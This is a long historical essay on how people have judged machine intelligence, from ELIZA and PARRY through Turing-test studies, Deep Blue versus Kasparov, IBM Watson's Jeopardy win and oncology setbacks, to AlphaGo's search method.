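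Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. A draft in Weizenbaum's archive outlines experiments on understanding and misunderstanding in conversation, but he never ran them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied people's conversations with such programs but never published the work. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, who were studying something else, reported that plausible computer conversation often led to disputes about the machine's intelligence.

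The *ELIZA effect*, the habit of reading understanding into simple programs that use language, is therefore named after a case with little evidence behind it. The effect is probably real, and people still invoke it, as they did in 2022 when a Google engineer said the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. But we cannot tell from the early stories how common or strong it was.

Some of them may not even be about Weizenbaum's program. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, explain that academics mostly knew a copy that Bernie Cosell had written in another programming language, while home-computer users typed in a short version from a 1977 magazine. Nobody had seen the original code for at least fifty years when Shrager and an archivist found a printout in 2021. Lane and colleagues wrote several missing functions and fixed a one-character error, and by December 2024 they had the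 program running and able to hold complete conversations again.

Weizenbaum also described an opposite habit, now called the *AI effect*, of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. He wrote that when people learn how a program works, they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. ELIZA belonged there, but understanding a program is not in itself a reason to demote it, since Chinook plays checkers just as well when people know how it works.

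### PARRY

In 1971, the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had advised Weizenbaum, finished PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. The program checked each typed sentence for word patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a number labelled "anger", a physical threat raised one labelled "fear", and either raised a third, "mistrust". Kind or neutral sentences lowered all three. PARRY then picked a reply from lists of prepared sentences, based on the topic and the three levels. If it recognised nothing, it replied by asking what the interviewer meant, continuing the topic or changing the subject.

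Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one "patient" was a computer and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf repeated the test with computer scientists, in case critics objected that psychiatrists know little about computers, and the computer scientists did no better.

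Psychiatrists' failure to identify PARRY as a program is weak evidence that it could pass for a person. In a further experiment, described in *How to Use and How Not to Use Turing-Like Tests*, Colby and Hilf (1973) tested a version that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed, and psychiatrists could not identify that one either.

| Judges | Program | Correct identifications |
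|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 32 of 67 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | PARRY with random replies | 34 of 69 (49%) |

The strength of evidence for a claim depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim would be that PARRY followed what interviewers said to it. A program that certainly did not follow what was said to it got the same result, so the ratio is close to 1 and the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

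The setting explains much of this. People expect a paranoid patient to be evasive and to take offence, so a reply that missed the point looked like a symptom. In one transcript the interviewer asked why people stared at the patient, and PARRY replied, "What about my looks?" Nobody had told the interviewers that a computer was involved, so they had no reason to ask questions meant to expose one. The judges who did know could only read the transcripts. Pfungst had tested Clever Hans by taking away the help the horse might be using. A similar test of PARRY would have let informed judges ask their own questions, and Colby and Hilf admitted that the 1971 program would not pass it.

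They learned more by asking psychiatrists to rate the transcripts on scales. PARRY scored higher than real patients for failing to understand language, and the random version scored higher still. The transcripts did contain signs of the difference between machine and patient, but asking which patient was the machine was too crude a test to reveal them.

### The conversation test since 2014

Colby and Hilf were adapting a test that the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was only a forecast. Turing's standard for passing was whether judges would be wrong as often as they were in a similar game in which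 a man pretended to be a woman.

In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. The organisers at the University of Reading treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark and announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. The character also made the test easier, much as PARRY's paranoia had, because judges could attribute ignorance to his age and odd English to his nationality. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize for a robust pass.

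Researchers later compared newer programs with ELIZA. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges talked to one partner at a time and took ELIZA for a human in 22% of games, against 20% for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The first convincing pass came in work that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released in 2025. Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports 1,023 five-minute games in which 284 people took turns as judges and as human witnesses. Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Others received only a few facts about the game and an instruction to convince the judge they were human.

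Each figure below is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human. A judge guessing at random would choose it half the time.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
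| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA was the control here, as random replies had been for PARRY. Inattentive judges would have taken every system for the human about 50% of the time, so ELIZA's low scores show that the judges in this experiment could spot a weak machine. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three-quarters of games, more often than if they had been unable to tell the two apart. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit to answer the complaint that five minutes was too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

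These results are good evidence that the models could pass as human in a short chat with a stranger, but much weaker evidence that they were intelligent. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that could do far less. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and relied more on style and personality. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one said that an AI would not be "so rude". Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot fully explain the results, because a winning machine must seem more human than the actual person beside it. That is fair, but how human a machine seems depends on what judges think people and machines are like.

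A Finnish test shows how far those ideas can mislead. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. In 36 games with no time limit, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges often treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. In the 23 rounds where they gave that reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. With only 36 games and no weak program for comparison, this is weaker evidence of a pass than the American results, but it shows that a cue people trusted was no longer reliable.

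People did pick out the machines in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which put several humans and several AI agents into timed group chats. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which may have given them away. In the Finnish test, the model had instructions to match the length of the human's answer.

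## Computer chess and its critics, 1957–1997

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. No program beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In the years between, people credited chess programs with skill they lacked and announced limits that later programs passed. Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost in 1997, seems to have both overrated and underrated the machine in a single game.

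### Simon's ten years

Simon had little evidence for his forecast. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had written a program that could beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later an IBM program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw then wrote a program, and in 1958 they said only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves.

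By 1959, chess programs were reputed to play better than they did. That year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy meeting that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some way into the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said machines were "already capable of a good game", though no program was. Dreyfus blamed Simon and his colleagues for letting the myth grow. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, called that charge unfounded and pointed out that Dreyfus had taken many of the difficulties he described from Simon and Newell's own papers. Simon and Newell had themselves described the early programs' chess as mediocre.

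Dreyfus concluded in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which was about right for the programs that existed then. According to a history by the Computer History Museum, a program that MIT students finished in 1962 played competently against amateurs, but later programmers who knew chess well thought it played exceedingly poorly. Dreyfus was less careful about checkers. He repeated the story that Arthur Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, and he used checkers as his example of a game that computers could handle. Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic of the 1960s, had therefore accepted a false alarm and relied on it in his argument about chess.

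### Counting out and zeroing in

Dreyfus wanted to explain why checkers programs had succeeded and chess programs had failed. Part of the reason is that chess offers more legal moves. Papert takes 30 as a plausible average for a chess position and 7 for checkers. To look six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, a program would have to consider 7⁶ sequences in checkers, or about 118,000, and 30⁶ in chess, or 729 million. A 1960s chess program therefore had to use rules of thumb to discard most moves without examining them. Dreyfus argued that every known rule either threw away some good moves or left too many to search.

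People seemed to avoid the problem altogether. Dreyfus quoted a player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". The player could hardly have found the rook by counting out, since people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought it made little sense to suppose that the player had counted unconsciously. If unconscious counting were fast and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow conscious counting halfway through, and if it were poor, doing the same thing consciously would hardly help. He suggested that cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's awareness, made one area look promising.

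Dreyfus's second argument was about the word "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether a capture would allow checkmate. Some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A person makes the idea only as precise as the position requires. Dreyfus argued that a computer must either use a crude definition and play crudely, or try to take everything into account, reason in a circle and never make a move.

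Dreyfus's account of how people play chess was good. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players to think aloud in 1938 and found that grandmasters analysed no more possibilities than players just below them, but went straight to the best ones, as Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine*. Dreyfus's mistake was to assume that a machine would have to do the same. Papert objected that our impressions of how our own minds work do not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size and speed of computers, and that his theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had admitted that he did not know how refined a program's definitions would need to be for good or even mediocre chess. He still concluded that "the boundary is near" and that significant progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of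 computer.

### Mac Hack VI

In November 1966 Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a strong chess player, began writing Mac Hack VI. On 21 January 1967 it entered a weekend tournament in Boston, where colleagues relayed its moves by teletype. It lost four games and drew one, and a newspaper reported "MIT Computer Loses to Human in Chess". CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history on an anthropology blog, says that the state chess federation eventually rated it at around 1200 based on those games. Hoekenga gives 1200 as about the median for an American tournament player. An improved version played in April and reached a performance rating of 1820.

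Dreyfus played the program that year and lost. Papert, who had arranged the game, was delighted. A newsletter printed the moves under a sentence Dreyfus had written about amateur chess, and Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

The defeat proves little about how well Mac Hack could play. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and a chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* thought he was simply a beginner. The program's tournament games are far better evidence. Dreyfus was also right that his sentence described the programs of 1965, and Mac Hack made it out of date within two years. But he had used the weakness of those programs as evidence that computers were near their limit, and that inference had failed. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was not a significant development, the supposed limit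 left room for better chess than most people play, and if it was, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit was unreliable.

People have since exaggerated Hubert Dreyfus's claim about computer chess. CASTAC says he believed that a computer could not beat even a child. "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", his 1965 paper, reports that one program had lost to a child.

Simon's ten years ran out the same year, when the best program still lost to ordinary club players. He was badly wrong about the date, as many AI forecasters have been, but right that digital computers could do it.

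### Levy's bet and Hofstadter's guess

David Levy, a Scottish International Master, one rank below grandmaster, made a much narrower claim than Dreyfus. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy, another founder of AI, and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, although the program took one game, the first a computer had won against a master. In 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University.

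Levy's bet specified a person, a task and a deadline, so everyone could agree on who had won. Because the bet made no claim about what computers could never do, his loss to one in 1989 does not count against it, whereas Mac Hack did count against Dreyfus's boundary.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Kasparov said something similar in 1989, after beating Deep Thought in a two-game match. He said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible.

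Such views were common among the people who built the machines. In 1949 Claude Shannon, who worked out the basic design of chess programs, hoped chess would be a "wedge" for attacking more important problems. Hofstadter and Kasparov went further and thought a machine could not play chess at the top level without the rest of human intelligence.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Some of Deep Thought's designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which looked ahead and scored positions in the same basic way as Samuel's checkers program. *Deep Blue* (Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the 1997 machine, which had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves, the others carried on from there, and the chips searched the last four or five moves of each line and scored the resulting positions. In its longer searches during the match, Deep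 Blue averaged 126 million positions a second.

Even that speed was not enough to try every sequence of moves. In three minutes, Deep Blue covered every line to an average depth of about 12 *ply*, where a ply is one move by one side. With 30 moves to choose from at each ply, there would be 30¹² sequences of that length, and trying them all at 126 million a second would take more than 130 years.

A method called *alpha-beta pruning* made up most of the difference. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds a reply that wins its queen for nothing. It can skip the remaining replies, because the second move is already worse than the first and no other reply could improve it. Unlike the rules of thumb that Dreyfus criticised, this method never discards the best move at the depth searched. According to the Computer History Museum, it can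 cut the number of choices at each step from 38 to about 6. Six choices at each of 12 ply give roughly 2.2 billion sequences, which would take about 17 seconds to search.

Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. When a move was clearly better than all its alternatives, or was the only legal one, the side making it received "credit". Once that side had more than two ply of credit, the program extended the line. This concentrated the search on long chains of threats and forced replies, where a strong human would also look furthest. In exchange, the designers gave up about two ply of depth everywhere else. When they tested a smaller version on a position from game 2 of the match, a nominal 12-ply search followed its longest lines for an estimated 29 to 39 ply.

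Each chip scored positions by adding up values for about 8,000 features it could recognise. Some features were simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square, while others depended on context. A rook gained value on a column with no pawns in the way, and more if the column led towards the enemy king, but the bonus for attacking the king shrank as pieces left the board. The team set most of these values by hand, with help from grandmasters. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, they decided the search was good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the scoring.

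This design is an answer to Dreyfus's argument about danger. Deep Blue's definitions were fairly crude, as he had said they would have to be, but it did not need to work out in the abstract whether a piece was in danger. It could play out the captures and check whether it lost the piece, and the crude definitions mattered less as it searched deeper.

### A machine fault and a hidden grandmaster

Kasparov played the new version in New York in May 1997. He won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he played an early move out of order and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3½–2½. Much of the later argument concerns two moves in the first two games.

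Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing but could have held out for longer. Instead it moved a rook to a useless square, and it resigned a move later. In the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell said that a bug had made the program play a random move. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. The statistician Nate Silver, in a 2012 book quoted by Boyd (2015), wrote that Kasparov decided the strange move "must be a sign of superior intelligence". On Silver's account, the bug led Kasparov to overrate the machine and resign game 2 too early.

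The evidence for the bug is good. Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu describes it independently in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum page headed by Robert Hyatt, quotes the passages. Hsu says that the same fault, connected with how the program managed its time, had cost a smaller version a pawn in a training game, and that another team member fixed it on the night after game 1. Campbell and Hsu both worked for IBM, but neither had much to gain from admitting to a bug.

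The evidence that it affected Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell called this his theory and said he did not know whether it was true. His account of the late-night analysis was hearsay. Kasparov, answering through his aide Mig Greengard, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. He had reasons to deny it, but nobody has produced a remark of his from 1997 that supports the theory. The claim that he read depth into an accident is therefore a guess.

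Greengard thought the real shock came in game 2. Kasparov had left some weak pawns as bait, expecting the computer to send its queen after them. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then placed its bishop to shut off his only chance of counterplay. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". He resigned soon after the bishop move, and the next day people following the game online found a way he could probably have drawn. According to Greengard, Kasparov assumed that the computer would never have allowed a draw. Poe had made much the same mistake when he wrote that a pure chess machine would always win.

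Kasparov also suspected that a human player had helped the machine during the game. The Turk's audiences had been in the opposite position, since they thought they were watching a machine when a hidden man was playing. Kasparov asked for printouts of the program's calculations, and IBM refused until the match was over. It then declined a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that IBM held back the detailed logs until after it had dismantled the machine, but Hoekenga reports that Kasparov received his printouts the day after the match.

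Hyatt, who wrote strong chess programs, reproduces the log for the bishop move, and it looks like an ordinary search. Deep Blue at first rated the queen move highest. When it searched one step deeper, that move's score fell from 55 to 32, and it switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. It played the bishop move after just over three minutes.

Other programs can find the same moves, which is more useful evidence than a log because a log could be forged. Kasparov had claimed that none could evaluate the position correctly even weeks later. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that programs of the time that evaluated positions well could find the bishop move. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, ran newer programs on the position one move earlier, and they chose the pawn exchange that Deep Blue had played. Kasparov's suspicion therefore rested on the false belief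 that a computer could not have played these moves. The results don't prove that nobody interfered, since a grandmaster could have found the moves too.

IBM could have settled more of the dispute at the time by letting outsiders watch the machine analyse the position again. Even then, Deep Blue might have chosen a different move, because small timing differences between its processors could change a search's result. Kasparov took twenty years to change his mind. *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017) quotes his 2017 book, in which he wrote that his answer to whether Deep Blue had cheated was now "no".

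### The brute-force argument

People often dismiss Deep Blue by saying that it won by brute force. The premises of this argument are that Deep Blue's method was unlike a human player's and that a machine with a different method does not have the ability.

The first premise is mostly true. Deep Blue could examine more than 20 billion positions in three minutes, while a person examines fewer than 100 before moving. *Learning to Play* (2026) says Deep Blue's success was "rightfully billed as the success of brute force". The Computer History Museum agrees that it won mainly by being faster, using much the same software techniques as programs from twenty years earlier. However, a Hot Chips conference slide about the chip describes speed as "secondary" and says the designers wanted to include every scoring rule they could find in chess books. Much of what the machine used in its calculations was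 human knowledge, so "brute force" fairly describes how it differed from Kasparov but not its whole design.

The second premise is false for chess. Playing chess well means finding good moves in unfamiliar positions, which does not require a human method. Deep Blue worked out its moves on the spot for most of the match, though it would have been fair to object if it had only memorised good moves. It did have a library of openings and a database of endings with few pieces, but Campbell and colleagues say that none of the openings they had prepared specially for Kasparov came up, and that the endgame database played no critical role.

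People also apply the label "artificial intelligence" inconsistently. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) describes a 1997 magazine article whose writer dismissed Deep Blue's play in game 1 as mere calculation and "not artificial intelligence", then found brilliance, creativity and humanity in its win in game 2. The team had fixed a bug between the games, but Deep Blue still chose its moves by search, so the writer was judging its method by how the moves looked.

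A better objection is that six games are too few to show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. If two equal players each had a 25% chance of winning any game, with a 50% chance of a draw, each would win a six-game match about 39% of the time. Kasparov also resigned a game he could probably have drawn and blundered in the opening of another. The result is therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but very strong evidence that it could play at the highest level, since an ordinary master would have had almost no chance of scoring 3½ points against him. Later programs removed the remaining doubt that computers could surpass the best human players. By 2014, ChessBase was saying that a program running on a phone could outperform Deep Blue.

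Deep Blue was still not generally intelligent, and its designers never claimed it was. It could not read a book or write a play, so Hofstadter and Kasparov had been wrong to think that a machine able to beat the champion would have such abilities. The designers said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would have the sense to run out and the machine would sit there. Schaeffer compared the champion checkers and chess programs to savants, each needing years of human work to do one thing.

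Dreyfus also held that playing chess well requires the intuitive process he called zeroing in. Since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, that claim can be true only if Deep Blue was doing something equivalent to zeroing in, and not just counting out.

Dreyfus's wider argument was about language and everyday situations, which Deep Blue did not test. He thought progress there would need a machine that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and that such a machine could not be a digital computer. He was right that the methods of 1965 would not be enough, but he was wrong about the hardware, since neural networks now work with patterns and similarities on digital computers.

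### When changing the test is fair

After 1997 many people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence, a standard example of the AI effect. The Computer History Museum says the same has happened to search in general, once the central idea of AI, which now seems like an ordinary computer technique. McCarthy had considered chess a central problem for the field, but after Deep Blue he complained that it had produced no new theories of how to imitate human intelligence.

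Sceptics had a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue won, although such changes are sometimes made in bad faith. Chess had become a test because people believed that nothing could play it well without broader abilities, and Deep Blue was strong evidence against that belief. Doctors likewise stop relying on a symptom as a test for a disease when they find that it also appears in healthy people, because it does not measure what they thought.

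The change is fair only if it concerns what chess shows about other abilities. A critic can fairly say that Deep Blue's chess is no evidence of general intelligence, but not that Deep Blue could not really play chess. Someone who makes this change should also be less confident that the next task said to require human intuition really does. The board game Go was one such task. Dreyfus had put it in the same class as chess, and computers still played it badly in 1997.

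## Watson and AlphaGo, 2011–2023

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Both wins were genuine, but IBM then used the Watson name in cancer care, where the expectations raised by the quiz show turned out to be a false alarm. Programs built like AlphaGo can still beat any professional at normal Go, but an amateur learned to beat one such program almost every time.

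### How Watson chose an answer

In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. Wrong answers cost money, so contestants have to judge before they press whether they know the answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how IBM's machine did this without an internet connection, using a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts.

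Given the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson analysed the wording, ran several kinds of search and took several hundred candidate answers from the results. A quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson then searched again for each remaining candidate, adding it to the words of the clue, and found passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs rated the candidates against this evidence. A program that counted shared words would have rated Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compared grammatical roles rated Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Others checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in 1594, Watson could reject Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and keep Cervantes.

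Watson combined the scores using weights learned from old questions with known answers. It used the results to rank the possible answers and estimate how likely the top one was to be right, and it pressed the buzzer only when that estimate was high enough. With perfect estimates, a system that can answer only 40% of all clues would be right 80% of the time if it attempted half of them. In tests on clues it had not seen before, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted 70% of them. An older IBM system, adapted to the quiz in four weeks, had answered 13% of all clues correctly.

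### The buzzer and the Chinese room

Watson finished the televised match with $77,147. Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, had $24,000, and Brad Rutter had $21,600. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reports that Watson benefited from what IBM's researchers called the "buzzer factor". A light tells contestants when they may press the buzzer, and pressing early locks them out for a moment. Jennings and Rutter tried to anticipate the light, while Watson waited for it but could press within 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. In the second round, Watson was first on 24 of 30 questions.

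The buzzer probably inflated Watson's margin, since all three players must often have known the same answer, but it cannot explain how Watson got its answers right. The tests on unseen clues are better evidence of Watson's accuracy, because they used thousands of clues and nobody was competing for the buzzer. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games, with large bets on single questions, would be weak evidence of the machine's accuracy.

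Watson's most famous mistake came in the final round, in the category "U.S. Cities", when it answered "What is Toronto?????" The question marks indicated very low confidence. On an ordinary clue Watson would not have buzzed in, but the final round requires an answer. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained that category titles were an unreliable guide to the type of answer, so Watson gave them little weight.

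The philosopher John Searle objected that Watson had understood nothing. The blog post *Just FYI* quotes his *Wall Street Journal* article, headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for manipulating them. He could follow the rules to produce sensible Chinese replies without knowing any Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

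Hospitals could not use Searle's argument to predict what Watson would be able to do, whether or not he was right about understanding, because the argument would apply equally to a program that gave flawless cancer advice. Ferrucci's warning was much more useful. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that he told colleagues at IBM that the machine was built to find word patterns and predict quiz answers, and might well fail a second-grade reading comprehension test.

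### From the quiz to the clinic

In 2010, IBM's team tested how well Watson's skill carried over to questions from TREC, a long-running research competition whose questions were simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson got 51% right. After the team added parts designed for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions, it got 67%, nearly as good as its score on *Jeopardy!*. The team could adapt the design to a new task, but even another set of factual questions required new components and new questions with known answers.

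The day after the broadcast, IBM was advertising plans to apply Watson to health care, finance and law. It was about to announce, with two universities, a "physician's assistant" that it hoped to offer in as little as 18 months. Markoff wrote that Watson had shown "its facility with medical diagnosis" during the match. The clue described a sleep disorder that makes people nod off while standing up, and Watson answered "What is narcolepsy?" Watson had named a disease from its definition, whereas a doctor has to start from a patient, whose symptoms may fit several diseases and whose notes may be incomplete.

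The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a bedside tool that would read patients' records and the medical literature and then recommend treatments. Watson struggled with the abbreviations, errors and writing styles in doctors' notes, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its records system. The hospital shelved the project in 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the cost as more than $62.1 million, from a University of Texas audit. The audit also found breaches of purchasing rules, so the project's problems were not only technical.

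IBM's main product, Watson for Oncology, worked quite differently from the quiz machine. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that the program's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. The program searched the literature only for background reading to accompany advice the doctors had already determined. STAT compared it to the chess-playing Turk, a little unfairly, since IBM advertised the hospital's role and the doctors did their work in advance. But an IBM sales representative had said the system could find "even new approaches" to cancer, and staff at one Florida hospital told patients they were getting a worldwide consultation.

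STAT's reporters also watched three of the doctors train the program on bladder cancer. The doctors had to mark each treatment green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). For many cases they had no good evidence to go on, so Watson could not learn from known correct answers, as it had for quiz questions.

### What agreement with doctors measured

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often its advice matched the treatment chosen by a hospital's own specialists. An unpublished Danish study found agreement of about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists much higher figures from Asia, including 96.4% for lung cancer at an Indian hospital.

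*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Watson rated the specialists' choice green or orange in 81.5% of 1,807 cases, and green in 52.7% of 2,463 cases. Agreement varied a great deal by cancer and stage. The table gives the share of cases rated green or orange.

| Cancer | Stages I–III | Stage IV |
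|---|---|---|
| Breast | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Colorectal | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Lung | 63.0% | 90.8% |
| Stomach | 68.8% | 41.9% |

These agreement rates are hard to interpret. A program that copies standard practice will agree with competent doctors without improving on them, and none of the figures show whether patients did better. Low agreement may not reflect a flaw in the program. In one Chinese review, the main reason for disagreement was that patients could not afford the recommended treatment. It would have helped to know how often specialists at two good hospitals agree with each other, but that figure is missing. STAT found no independent study of whether the product worked, and all but one of the studies it found involved a paying customer or IBM staff.

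In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, writes that no patients were harmed and that the documents attributed the errors to training on hypothetical cases. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and said 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. By 2021 IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold the health division. The encyclopedia article *IBM Watson* puts the sale price at $1 billion and the cost of the business at $4 billion.

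IBM took about ten years to give up a claim about Watson that its chief scientist had doubted at the start. Some outsiders overcorrected by treating Watson as nothing but a brand. But in 2021 the Allen Institute for AI compared language tools for *The New York Times* on tasks such as picking out names and judging the sentiment of a sentence. Watson's tools did as well as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sometimes better.

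### A hundred years, or ten

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Two months after Deep Blue's win at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gave good reasons for pessimism. A player has about 200 moves to choose from, compared with 35 in chess, so four moves can produce 1.6 billion sequences, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Worse, nobody knew how to score a position. Chess programs could start by adding up the values of the pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and one more stone can capture a large group that looked safe.

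From about 2005, programmers got round the scoring problem with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays random moves from a position to the end of the game thousands of times and counts how often each side wins. If move A leads to a win in 73% of these games and move B in 54%, A is probably better. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, written by Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues in 2014, put the best programs at the level of strong amateurs on the full board. Schaeffer, who had led the Chinook checkers team, now thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the grandmasters, though ten years earlier he had not expected to live to see it. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, guessed that year that beating them would take about ten more years, but said he did not like making predictions.

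In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described this as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The *policy network* had learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in human games, so the search could concentrate on a few plausible moves. The *value network* supplied the scoring that Go programs had lacked. It had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position.

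At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of the lines already tried through that move. *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours humanlike moves at first but shrinks as the search keeps trying them, so the search tries other moves too. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

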